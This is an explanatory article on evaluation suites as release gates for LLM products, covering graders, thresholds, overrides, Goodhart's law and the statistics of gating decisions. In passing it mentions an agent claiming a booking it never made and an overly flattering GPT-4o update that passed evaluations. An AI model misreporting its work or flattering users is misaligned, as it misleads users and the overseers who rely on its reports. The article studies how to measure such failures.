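# Evaluation suites as automatic release gates, and what gating does to measurement

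## What a release gate is and how it works

A release gate is a rule that stops a change to a software system unless the changed version passes a fixed set of tests. Conventional software teams have used such rules for decades as part of continuous integration, the practice of automatically building and testing software after every change. Teams that build products on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do the same with evaluations, tests of how an AI system behaves. When an engineer rewords the model's instructions or switches to a newer model, a few dozen or a few hundred test cases run, and the change does not reach users if the score is too low.

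Release gates borrow their logic from conventional software testing, and that logic fits language models imperfectly. Most conventional programs return the same output for the same input, so a failed test usually points to a defect. A language model may answer a question well on one attempt and badly on the next, and many of its answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong. An evaluation suite therefore gives a noisy, partial measurement, which the gate turns into a yes or a no. Gating also changes the measurement, because people respond to a score that can hold up their work. Evidence on how much this matters comes from statistical theory, controlled experiments, field studies of conventional testing, and AI teams' published records of their own releases and failures.

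### Tasks, trials and graders

The field has not yet settled on its terms. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comment, the US standards agency NIST describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asks which terms the field should standardise. The most usable definitions come from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the same month. An evaluation, or eval, is a test of an AI system that consists of an input and a rule for scoring the output. A task is a single test case, and a trial is one attempt at it. A grader is the code, model or person that scores a trial. An evaluation suite is a collection of tasks that a team runs and scores together.

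A single task can have several graders. In Anthropic's example of a customer-support agent, a frustrated customer wants a refund. One grader is a language model (a judge model) that uses a written rubric to assess whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the shop's policy. The other graders are code. They check whether the ticket is marked as resolved and the refund as processed, and they search the log for the required actions of verifying the customer's identity, issuing a refund no larger than 100 and sending a confirmation. The conversation may take at most ten turns. Checking the final state matters because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

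Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it rejects good answers in an unexpected form. Judge models can grade open-ended answers, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibrating against human ones. Human graders set the standard for quality but are too slow and expensive to consult on every change. A gate that runs many times a day therefore relies on code and judge models, and people check these graders occasionally.

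Because outputs vary, Anthropic recommends running several trials per task, and the team then has to decide how many must succeed for the task to pass. One success may be enough for a tool that can propose several solutions, but customers expect a support agent to work every time. An agent that succeeds on 75% of trials will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

Anthropic also separates capability evaluations from regression evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do, and it should start with a low pass rate because it tracks progress on things the agent still does badly. A regression evaluation checks whether a change has made the agent worse at something it used to do well, and it should pass nearly 100% of the time. Only regression evaluations make sensible gates, because another failure on a task the agent has always failed is no reason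 to stop a release.

Once an agent reliably passes a set of capability tasks, those tasks can "graduate", in Anthropic's word, into the regression suite, where they run continuously to catch backsliding. Engineers have already tuned the agent to pass many of these tasks, so a high score partly reflects that work and is weaker evidence about requests nobody has tuned for.

### One change goes through the gate

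Training material from Anthropic includes a worked example of a gate, set at an insurer whose customer portal shows the status of claims. The insurer's engineers use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and reads standing instructions from a project file. One instruction is not to log full requests or responses from the claims system, because they can contain personal data.

An engineer proposes a shorter version of the file without that line. The line looks redundant because other safeguards already keep any data field tagged as personal out of the logs. The engineer submits the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it merges into the shared code.

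The pull request changes the instruction file, so the suite starts automatically. For each task, a script makes a scratch copy of an older version of the code, deletes the evaluations folder so that the agent cannot find the checks used to grade it, and copies in the shortened instructions. In one task, the agent must add debug logging to the part of the program that reports a claim's status. When it finishes, five checks grade the result. The program's own tests must pass, the code must meet the style rules, and the agent must not have deleted any line from the existing tests. The logs must not contain any field tagged as personal or the body of any response.

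Without the deleted line, the agent logs the whole response. Four checks pass, including the check for tagged fields, since none of the response's three fields is tagged. The fifth check fails because one field is free text, and in the made-up test claim it contains a customer's name and phone number. The threshold is that every evaluation must pass, so this failure stops the merge. The reviewer sees which check failed and which log line caused it, and the instruction goes back into the file before the change merges.

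The suite in this example caught the leak because someone had already written a check for that specific problem. A suite with only the first four checks would have passed the edit, much as OpenAI's evaluations passed an overly flattering update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025.

Events other than edits to instructions can trigger a test run. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes rerunning a frozen regression suite whenever the model version, prompt templates, retrieval method or underlying documents change. The insurer's suite also runs every night. Microsoft's *Build regression testing pipelines to detect agent drift* notes that an agent's quality can drift even when nobody has changed the code, for instance because the underlying model is new, which is a reason to test without waiting for an edit.

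Zhou's frozen suite is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advice to keep the suite live and turn every production incident into a permanent new task. Adding tasks keeps the suite current as the product changes, but it loses the comparability over time that freezing provides, because 92% in March and 92% in June are then scores on different tests.

### The rules a gate can apply

Anthropic says that a suite of 20 to 50 evaluations may set its threshold below a perfect score. This is hard to avoid in larger suites where some of the graders are judge models. For example, suppose an online shop tests its support assistant on a suite of 200 tasks covering refunds, cancellations, escalations and other requests. Each run tries every task once. The assistant's true pass rate is 92%, meaning that each trial independently has a 92% chance of passing, whatever the task. The gate blocks a change that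 scores below 90%.

On average, 184 tasks pass, and the gate blocks the release at 179 or fewer. The difference is only five tasks, so bad luck alone can sometimes block a release. Anthropic would want a pass rate higher than 92% from a pure regression suite, but 92% is plausible for a suite that mixes long-solved tasks with harder ones. Real tasks also differ in difficulty, so "true pass rate" could mean accuracy on a fixed set of questions or accuracy across the larger population of similar questions, a distinction NIST makes. Giving every possible task the same 92% chance of passing makes the two equal and keeps the arithmetic simple.

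The 90% line is an absolute floor, so an assistant that used to score 97% could fall to 91% and still pass. To catch such a fall, a team can set a maximum drop from a baseline, the earlier version it compares with the candidate. TensorFlow Model Analysis, a Google library for evaluating machine-learning models, supports both kinds of rule, separately or together, and measures the change from the baseline as a difference or a ratio. One configuration in its documentation requires a score of at least 0.7 and allows a drop of no more than one ten-billionth, which is effectively zero. This is strict but workable for a conventional classifier that gives identical answers on identical data. It would block many harmless changes to a language model, because the model's score varies from run to run.

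The choice of baseline also affects what a gate lets through. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) compares each candidate with the latest baseline, while Microsoft's material describes a "gold baseline" that every new version has to meet. If each accepted release becomes the next baseline, a series of small permitted drops can add up to a large one without any release breaking the rule.

An average can also hide a drop in one group of tasks. Suppose 20 of the 200 tasks concern refunds, and a prompt edit cuts the passes among them from 18 to 14 without changing the other results. The overall score falls from 184 to 180, which is exactly 90%, so the change is released even though the assistant now fails 6 of the 20 refund tasks. Scoring each group of related tasks, or slice, separately and setting a floor for each would catch this. However, the refund score would be based on only 20 trials,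 so chance would affect it much more than the overall score.

Some failures are serious enough that a high average score should not offset them. In Maiorano's harness for customer-support tickets, a run cannot pass the gate if the assistant violates company policy, for example by asking a customer for a password, however high the overall score. Tests like this, where a single failure blocks the release, suit behaviours that do real harm even once and that a grader can recognise reliably. If the grader is unreliable, one mistaken verdict can block the release.

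A failed rule need not mean outright rejection. In a companion paper, Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate with three outcomes for a marketing assistant. A version goes forward only if it meets all five of these floors:

- at least 80% of tasks succeed;
- at least 90% of multi-turn research tasks keep their context;
- 95% of responses arrive within 15 seconds;
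- at least 95% of safety tests pass;
- at least 80% of answers that need sources cite them.

If a version narrowly misses a floor, the gate holds it for an engineer to review. If any measure falls below 70% of its target, for example below 56% for citing sources, the gate rejects the version at once. Under the same rule, the gate would automatically reject the support assistant if it scored below 63%, or 126 tasks out of 200, and would send every score from 126 to 179 to a person. This kind of gate automates approvals and the rejection of clear failures, but leaves most of the contestable cases to human judgement.

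### Blocking tests, advisory tests and overrides

A blocking test can stop a release, while an advisory test only reports its result. Product literature blurs this difference. Microsoft's *Integrate evaluations into GitHub Actions*, for example, refers to "continuous quality gates" but says the scores "guide the merge decision", so whoever reads the scores still makes the decision.

The documentation of OpenShift, Red Hat's platform for running business applications, shows that a conventional software team requires much more of a test before letting it block a release. New test jobs start out as neither blocking nor advisory. After at least one sprint (a short planning cycle) and with a success rate of 70% or more, a job can become "informing" (advisory). It must keep that status for at least two more sprints before its owners can ask for blocking status, and the whole process normally takes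 nine weeks or longer. A job proposed for blocking status should fail at random less than 1% of the time. Its owners also take on duties, such as responding to a breakage within four working hours. In return, the release team reverts any change that breaks the job, rather than letting the change's author patch the problem and carry on.

OpenShift distinguishes functions that must never break from functions that must never regress. For the first group, a job runs once with up to two retries, which catches near-permanent failures but lets occasional ones through. For the second, many parallel runs let the team detect subtler declines, such as a test's pass rate falling from 99% to 85%. These runs cost more, and the team expects to add very few jobs of this kind. A test that passes 85% of the time will nearly always pass within three attempts, so the retry rule largely determines which regressions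 can block a release.

Advisory results carry more weight in practice than in principle. In a November 2024 mailing-list thread, *proposal to add a kubeadm PR blocking test job for k/k*, maintainers of Kubernetes, an open-source system, discussed whether a new test should block changes. One observed that people submitting changes do not distinguish between required and optional jobs when they see a failure. A non-blocking test would therefore have much of the effect of a blocking one, without the risk of stopping legitimate changes close to a deadline. This is one maintainer's impression, but if it holds elsewhere, a visible advisory score also creates some of the pressure that a gate does.

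Most gates can be bypassed. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains that repository owners can let people with certain roles, specific teams or automated apps bypass the repository's rules. Zhou recommends having different people build a feature and review its tests, and writing down in advance which results block a release, which call for further review and which start an incident response. In Anthropic's example, the team that owns the configuration change approves it. OpenShift's business owners make the final decision on which tests gate a release.

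Editing the suite is harder to notice than a formal bypass, which is at least recognizable as a bypass. In the insurer example, the script takes its checks from the pull request under test, so a pull request that weakened a check would be tested against the weakened version. Only a human reviewer who read the edit could stop it.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audits of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

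*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law, which are summarised in *Embedded Agency* (2019). All of them can occur at a release gate. In the regressional form, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so part of the lead of the best-scoring prompt out of twenty comes from things other than quality. In the extremal form, hard optimisation pushes a system out of the range in which score and quality moved together. For example, a judge model may rightly score polite answers above curt ones, then keep giving higher scores as politeness becomes grovelling. In the causal form, someone raises the score without advancing the goal, for instance by pasting the expected answers into the prompt. The adversarial form requires an agent with its own aims, such as a contractor whose payment depends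 on passing.

Goodhart's law is a tendency whose strength varies. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version, where pushing a measure too far doesn't help the true goal, from a strong version, where it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. The harmful version is more likely when extreme discrepancies are fairly common (a long-tailed distribution). For a release gate, this means that rare, severe failures outside the suite matter more than generally loose scoring.

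If the support assistant scores 89% on an advisory dashboard, someone may or may not look into it. At a gate, the same score blocks an engineer's finished change. The engineer can repair the change, but it is quicker to run the suite again and hope for 90%. The engineer can also adjust the prompt until a few of the failed tasks pass, argue that the grader was wrong, have a task removed, or ask for an exemption or a lower threshold. Any of these can produce a passing result, but only repairing the change reliably improves the assistant.

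This is hard to police because the other responses are sometimes correct. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after those faults were fixed and the model ran in a less restrictive setup. An engineer who blames the test may well be right, but has the same incentive to blame it when it is sound.

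Gating can weaken an evaluation suite in four ways. Coverage, the share of relevant behaviours that the suite examines, can shrink because stable, easily graded tasks make better blocking tests than behaviours that are hard to score. Engineers return to the same tasks each time a change is blocked, and this tuning to the gate may leave the system fitting the suite better than it fits its users. When tests fail at random, people learn to rerun them before looking for a cause, and a real regression can pass on the retry. The people who set thresholds usually know the current version's score and how a blocked release would affect them, which can influence the thresholds they choose.

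## The statistics of a single pass-or-fail decision

A gate makes mistakes even when nobody tries to get round it. The shop's support assistant has a true pass rate of 92% on its 200 tasks, and the gate requires 90%, or 180 passes. A harmless edit leaves the true rate at 92%. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible number of passes, and at that rate the chance of 179 or fewer is about 12%. The gate therefore blocks roughly one harmless edit in eight (a false block). If an edit does real damage and lowers the true rate to 88%, the assistant still gets 180 or more passes about 23% of the time (a false pass).

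Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other:

| Lowest passing score | Chance of blocking a harmless change (true rate 92%) | Chance of passing a harmful change (true rate 88%) |
|---|---|---|
| 88% (176 tasks) | 2% | 55% |
| 89% (178 tasks) | 5% | 38% |
| 90% (180 tasks) | 12% | 23% |
| 91% (182 tasks) | 25% | 11% |
| 92% (184 tasks) | 43% | 5% |

The best row depends on how bad each mistake is and on how many changes are harmful. If one change in ten is harmful, the expected loss per change is 0.1 × (chance of a false pass) × (loss from a false pass) + 0.9 × (chance of a false block) × (loss from a false block). When the two mistakes are equally bad, a threshold of 88% minimizes the expected loss. The best threshold rises to 90.5% when a false pass is ten times as bad as a false block, and to 93% when it is a hundred times as bad. The unchanged assistant would miss a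 93% threshold on 64% of runs, which no team would tolerate for long. A suite of 200 tasks is too small to separate 88% from 92% as reliably as that last case requires, so the team needs more tasks or a person to look at borderline results.

Some tools make the team say which mistake it would rather risk. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe a gate with two modes for unclear results. The "fp-free" mode accepts a new model only if the measurement clearly meets the condition, and the "fn-free" mode rejects it only if the measurement clearly fails. (A "false positive" here is a false pass. In a test that looks for regressions, the same term usually means a false block.)

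### Rerunning the same tasks and writing new ones

The 12% figure depends on the simplification that every task has the same 92% chance of passing. Suppose instead that 160 of the 200 tasks always pass and the other 40 each pass 60% of the time. The average score is still 92%, but only 40 results can change between runs, and the chance of a false block drops to about 7%. If 184 tasks always passed and 16 always failed, the score would be 92% on every run and the gate would never block a harmless change.

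A score that is the same on every run can still be misleading, because it depends on which tasks were written. If the same team had written a different 200 tasks to the same brief, the assistant might have failed 10 of them, or 22. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this uncertainty data noise, and calls the variation between repeated answers prediction noise. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* shows that the accuracy of two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not across the wider population of similar questions.

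With one trial per task, the total variance is the same however it divides between the two kinds. At a 92% pass rate on 200 tasks, the standard deviation is 1.9 points. If a gate tests whether an edit changed behaviour on these 200 tasks, only rerun noise matters. If it tests whether the assistant is good enough for customers, both kinds of variance matter, and rerunning the tasks reduces only one of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates how much rerunning helps when the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Two trials per task cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds.

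Tasks may also not be independent. A team might write 40 complaints and rephrase each one five ways to reach 200 tasks, but an assistant that fails one phrasing will probably fail the others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between scores within a group. On a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered error for Anthropic's models was 1.88 times the naive one. At that ratio, 200 tasks give about as much precision as 57 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests models on several paraphrases of each question, resamples whole questions for the same reason.

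Small suites also need a different method for calculating error bars, because the usual formula works only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true pass rates. At 100 tasks, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks they contained it even less often.

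The formula fails completely when every task passes. If the assistant gets all 20 refund tasks right, the formula gives 100% plus or minus zero. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100%. Miller uses the large-sample formula but suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions, far more than most release gates have. For suites of a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, the Wilson interval is safer and takes one line of code.

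### Retries

If an engineer can rerun a failed suite and the gate accepts any pass within three attempts, it blocks a harmless change only about 0.2% of the time. But it also lets the harmful change through about 54% of the time (1 − 0.773³), up from 23% with a single attempt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against selecting the best run after inspecting the results, and a retry rule makes that selection automatic.

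Extra runs reduce both kinds of error if the team combines all of them. If it always runs the suite three times and applies the 90% threshold to the combined 600 trials, the gate blocks about 3% of harmless changes and passes about 7% of harmful ones. This again assumes equal pass rates, which make a rerun as informative as a new task. If the team instead took the best of the three runs, the gate would pass 54% of harmful changes.

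Retrying only the failed tasks is more lenient still. With one retry each, the assistant passes 99.4% of tasks when its true pass rate is 92%, and 98.6% when it is 88%. The four-point regression shows up as a drop of less than one point, and a 90% threshold would almost never catch it.

That last score is called pass@2. In general, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. The earlier figure of 42% for an agent that succeeds on 75% of trials is its pass^3. The harmful change lowers the support assistant's pass^3 from 78% to 68%, a drop of ten points instead of four. But the noise grows too, so pass^3 is no better than a plain average at telling the versions apart, though it does measure the consistency that customers want.

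The 42% figure also depends on every task having the same 75% success rate. With independent trials, 42% is the lowest possible pass^3 for an average success rate of 75%. If three-quarters of the tasks always passed and the rest always failed, pass^3 would be 75%.

Real agents' results can differ greatly from the equal-rate formula's predictions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. One agent, built on the model Devstral-2, succeeded on 63.5% of trials. At that rate, the formula predicts that the agent would solve 10% of tasks in all of five trials and 99% in at least one. The measured figures were 49.1% and 76.2%, because the agent consistently solved many tasks and consistently failed many others. A team that wants to gate on pass^k therefore has to run repeated trials, because it can't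 calculate pass^k from the average score alone.

### Many checks at once

Scoring each slice separately stops a good average from hiding a broken feature, but every extra blocking check is another chance to block a harmless change. If 20 independent checks each have a 5% false-block rate, at least one will block a harmless change 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Checks that tend to fail together produce fewer false blocks, but still more than a single check.

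The standard correction requires stronger evidence before any one check blocks a release, which makes real regressions easier to miss. Suppose a larger suite has 20 slices of 20 tasks each, all with a true pass rate of 92%. If five or more failures in any slice block the release, the gate stops 31% of harmless changes. Raising the limit to seven reduces that to about 1%. But if an edit breaks refunds and lowers the true pass rate in that slice to 70%, the five-failure rule catches it 76% of the time and the seven-failure rule only 39%. With 20 tasks per slice, no limit gives both few false alarms and good detection, so slices that can block a release need to be few and large.

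*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for multiple comparisons with one of two standard methods, and it counts every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm, which suits blocking checks because a single false alarm is enough to stop a release. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It is less strict and better suited to an advisory report that someone will read.

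Another option is to combine the slices into a single test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this in simulations. Pooling all the tasks was best at detecting a decline spread across the suite. When only one group of tasks had got worse, it was better to take the largest standardised drop in any group and calculate how often chance alone would produce one that big.

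### Comparing two versions

A comparison with a baseline involves two noisy scores, so it takes more data than a fixed threshold. Suppose a team wants to catch a fall from 92% to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of blocking a harmless change and wants an 80% chance of catching the real fall (the test's power). If the two versions run on separate sets of tasks, each needs about 2,500:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.02² ≈ 2,500

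The first bracket comes from the two error rates, and the second is the variance of the two scores. The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so detecting a one-point drop takes roughly four times as many tasks as detecting a two-point drop.

Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks, which looks odd beside that number, applies to early development, when changes tend to have large effects. A 50-task gate can usually detect a large drop, but it misses most small ones. Even if the team knows the old version's 92% pass rate exactly, the gate has to tolerate seven failures to keep false blocks under 5%. It then catches a fall to 80% about four times in five, and a fall to 88% only about one time in four.

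Running both versions on the same tasks can sharply reduce the sample size needed. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon use an exact one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test. It ignores tasks on which the two versions agree and counts those that only the old version passed and those that only the new version passed. If the change did no harm, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, and the test calculates the probability of a split at least as unfavorable to the new version as the one observed.

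The prompt edit cut refund passes from 18 to 14 and left every other result unchanged. If no refund task improved, four tasks went from pass to fail and none went the other way. If either direction were equally likely, all four changes would be for the worse one time in 16, or 6%, which just misses the usual 5% cut-off. If the total instead fell by four because ten tasks got worse and six got better, chance would produce a split at least that bad 23% of the time. The overall score is 180 out of 200 in both cases, so a gate based only on that score would give the same result for both.

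If the two versions disagree on 6% of tasks, detecting the fall in pass rate from 92% to 90% takes about 920 tasks instead of 2,500. The smaller number depends on most tasks giving stable results. If every task had the same chance of passing, the versions would disagree on about 16% of tasks by luck, and detecting the fall would again take about 2,500. Disagreement well below 16% is realistic for some systems. When Kübler and colleagues reran an identical model with random sampling turned off, 1.3% of its results changed.

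Averaging several trials per task helps for the same reason. Wang gives figures for a programming test of 164 problems, with models that solve about half of them. If the comparison ignores the fact that both models answered the same problems and uses one trial per problem, their scores must differ by 11 points to be significantly different at the 5% level. Either pairing results by problem or averaging over trials lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

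For the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues studied, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs of all 500 tasks per version, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 36. These counts account only for variation between reruns, not for uncertainty about whether the difference would hold on tasks outside the 500.

Tasks on which the versions agree carry no information about a drop, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing tasks whose results are unlikely to change. On one 12,000-question test, they removed nearly half the questions and kept about 89% of the disagreements for one compressed model. This makes sense for repeated comparisons of near-identical models, but it is riskier for a product gate, because a task that has never failed may be the only one that covers an important feature.

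Guarantees that hold whatever the true pass rate require many more labelled examples. Renggli and colleagues start from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) examples, where ε is the permitted error and δ the chance of exceeding it. For an error of one percentage point and a reliability of 0.9999, that is more than 46,000 labels for a single model. Much of that total comes from assuming the worst case. For a model already known to be near 92%, the usual normal approximation gives about 10,000.

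Renggli and colleagues cut the number of labels needed by up to a hundredfold for common conditions, partly by using the share of predictions on which the old and new models differ. They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable for many users, since two to four engineers could produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. Two seconds may be enough to label a picture, but writing a task for a support agent, with a customer account and a checkable outcome, takes far longer.

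With a small suite, the decision also depends on whether the gate requires evidence of a drop or evidence that any drop is small. A gate that blocks only on a statistically significant drop will pass nearly everything, because few drops can reach significance with so few tasks. The alternative is to fix a tolerance in advance and require evidence that any drop is smaller. Suppose the two versions tie at 184 out of 200, with six tasks better and six worse. At 95% confidence, the true drop could still be as large as 2.8 points. A team that tolerates only two points would have to hold the release despite the identical scores.

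### Stopping early

Many changes are clearly fine or clearly bad long before the suite finishes, so sequential testing checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough. In the best-known method, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the team picks two possible true pass rates, here 92% and 88%, and tracks how likely the results are at 88% relative to 92%. This ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.88/0.92, or about 0.96, and each failure by 0.12/0.08, or 1.5. With a 5% false-block rate and a 20% false-pass rate, the gate blocks the change when the ratio reaches 16 and passes it when the ratio falls to 0.21.

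Thirty-six passes in a row are enough to let a change through. On average, the test takes about 160 trials if the change is harmless and 200 if it is harmful, compared with about 320 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that this method cut trials by 78% across three simulated agent scenarios. The saving matters when runs are expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that one regression check with 100 trials on each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 a run.

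The tasks must come in random order, or a suite that begins with easy ones will pass too many changes. Stopping after 36 tasks leaves some slices almost untested, so the method is better for checking the overall pass rate than for finding one broken feature.

Watching an ordinary test and stopping when the result looks good breaks its error-rate guarantee. Five evenly spaced looks at a test with a 5% error rate raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid whenever someone stops. They also tried choosing each question by how much it was likely to reveal, but choosing at random sometimes worked better.

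Related methods use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as a gambler's winnings from betting against a hypothesis. If the change is harmless, the game is fair, and a gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A gate can therefore block when the winnings reach 20 dollars and keep its false-block rate to at most 5%, however often anyone checks the results. Wald's ratio gives the winnings from one such bet. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), his test without the lower boundary is an example of the newer method.

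When a sequential test runs out of budget before reaching either boundary, Bhardwaj's tool returns a third verdict, "inconclusive". Maiorano's marketing-assistant gate also has a middle outcome, but it depends on how far the score is from a fixed target, so the gate treats a near miss on 20 tasks the same as a near miss on 2,000. An inconclusive verdict based on the amount of evidence would become rarer as the suite grew.

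### A published gate in finance

Most published gates do none of this. *Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes a gate that tests models on FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings. Claude Sonnet got 81.3% of them right and failed because the threshold was 85%. The published code compares the average score with the threshold and makes no allowance for uncertainty.

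The usual 95% interval around that score runs from about 75% to 88%, and the Wilson interval from 74% to 87%. Both include 85%, so the result does not show that the model's true accuracy is below the threshold. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 85% would score 81.3% or less about 13% of the time.

Failing the model may still have been right. De Jesus argues that a wrong number in a client's summary is a reportable incident, while a fault caught before release "costs nothing". The latter claim holds only if there is a fault, since a false block wastes time on investigation and delays a sound release. Even so, if wrong numbers are that serious, the bank should want evidence that accuracy is above 85%, and a score of 81.3% provides none. The model would need 137 correct answers out of 150, or 91%, for the lower end of the Wilson interval to exceed 85%. A bare 85% threshold falls between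 the two standards of proof, so the pass-or-fail result alone does not show that a rejected model is bad or that an accepted one is good.

The post is a vendor's demonstration. It appears on the website of Langfuse, whose software runs the evaluations, and gives no figures on how often the gate's verdicts turned out to be right. Some of its results rest on very little data. De Jesus says that a specialist prompt raised Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 100%, but this was on a ten-question sample, so the improvement is one question. (The post does say that only full runs count as evidence for reviewers.)

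Another of its gates tests an agent that drafts client updates. A single prohibited phrase, such as a promise of guaranteed profits, fails the whole run. Seven of the ten test briefs are meant to elicit such a phrase. An agent that used one in response to one in five of these briefs would still pass all seven 21% of the time.

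## The statistics of using one suite for many releases

These error rates apply to a single decision, but a gate is used for many. If a team submits ten harmful edits to the support assistant, each with a 23% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes is over 90%. Engineers also learn about the suite from each result and use that knowledge when they write the next version. Over many releases, this tuning to the gate can inflate the score, an effect statisticians call adaptive overfitting.

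### What a single pass or fail gives away

One pass-or-fail result can reveal the right answer to a test question. Suppose a program that sorts customers' messages into complaints and everything else has the lowest score that passes. A developer flips its answer on one test message and submits it again. If the gate now blocks the program, the original answer was right; otherwise it was wrong.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a practical attack of this kind on Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions. Entrants see the test questions but not the answers, and a public leaderboard scores each entry on part of the test set. The attacker submits many sheets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The kept sheets agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote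 combines these small advantages. In a simulation with 12,000 questions, the leaderboard used 4,000. The combined sheet scored well above 50% on those and about 50% on the other 8,000.

The attacker only needs to know whether each answer sheet scored at least 50%, so a pass-or-fail gate with that threshold would reveal enough. On a suite of 200 yes-or-no questions, 200 random answer sheets are enough to build one that scores about 71%. An engineer who improves a support assistant by keeping every prompt edit that passes and dropping every one that fails is doing a mild version of the same thing.

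### Counting the possible histories

Renggli and colleagues calculate how large a test set must be for its results to stay reliable under this kind of feedback. They start from the Hoeffding formula for a single model, ln(1/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance of exceeding it.

Suppose a team tests 32 models and the developers never see the results. The models then don't depend on the test set, and the chance that at least one estimate is too far off is at most the sum of the 32 separate chances. Dividing δ, the total chance of failure the team allows, by 32 for each model keeps that sum within δ. With an error tolerance of one percentage point and a reliability of 0.9999 (δ = 0.0001), the team needs ln(32/0.0001) / (2 × 0.01²), or 63,381 examples.

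If the developers do see the results, 32 is no longer the right number to divide by, because the second model may depend on how the first one did. Renggli and colleagues assume that a developer's next model follows from the starting model and the results so far. The developer then has one possible first submission, two possible second submissions (one after a pass and one after a fail), four possible third submissions, and so on. Over H releases that makes 2^H − 1 possible models, which they round up to 2^H. Nobody knows in advance which of these the developer will build, but each one is settled before anyone looks at the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. Dividing δ by 2^H covers them all:

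n = (H × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

For 32 releases and a reliability of 0.9999, this gives 6,279 examples at five-point accuracy and 156,955 at one-point accuracy.

The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of releases, but the required test set size depends on the logarithm of that number, so it grows only linearly. Each extra release adds ln 2 / (2ε²) examples, which is 139 at five-point accuracy and 3,466 at one-point accuracy. A fresh test set for every release would require far more examples, about 81,000 in total for five-point accuracy and two million for one-point accuracy.

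The same formula gives only a weak guarantee for a typical suite. If the support assistant's 200 tasks are a random sample of customers' requests, then with 95% confidence the score of a single release is at most 8.7 points too high. After 32 releases, that limit rises to 12.7 points if the results are hidden and 25 points if they are visible. These limits cover the worst case, in which a developer is trying to exploit the suite, and real developers may overfit much less. But a team that uses a 200-task suite for months is relying on its developers' habits to limit overfitting, because the statistical guarantee is so weak.

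Comparing two versions is more expensive still. A rule that requires the new model to beat the old one needs about 640,000 examples at one-point accuracy over 32 visible releases. If the two models disagree on at most 10% of examples, Renggli and colleagues get this down to 67,000. They also point out that only the disagreements need labels, and put the work at 2,188 labels for each new model, about three hours at five seconds a label. (Their formula for that last figure allows for only one release. With the allowance for 32 visible results, it gives about 6,800.)

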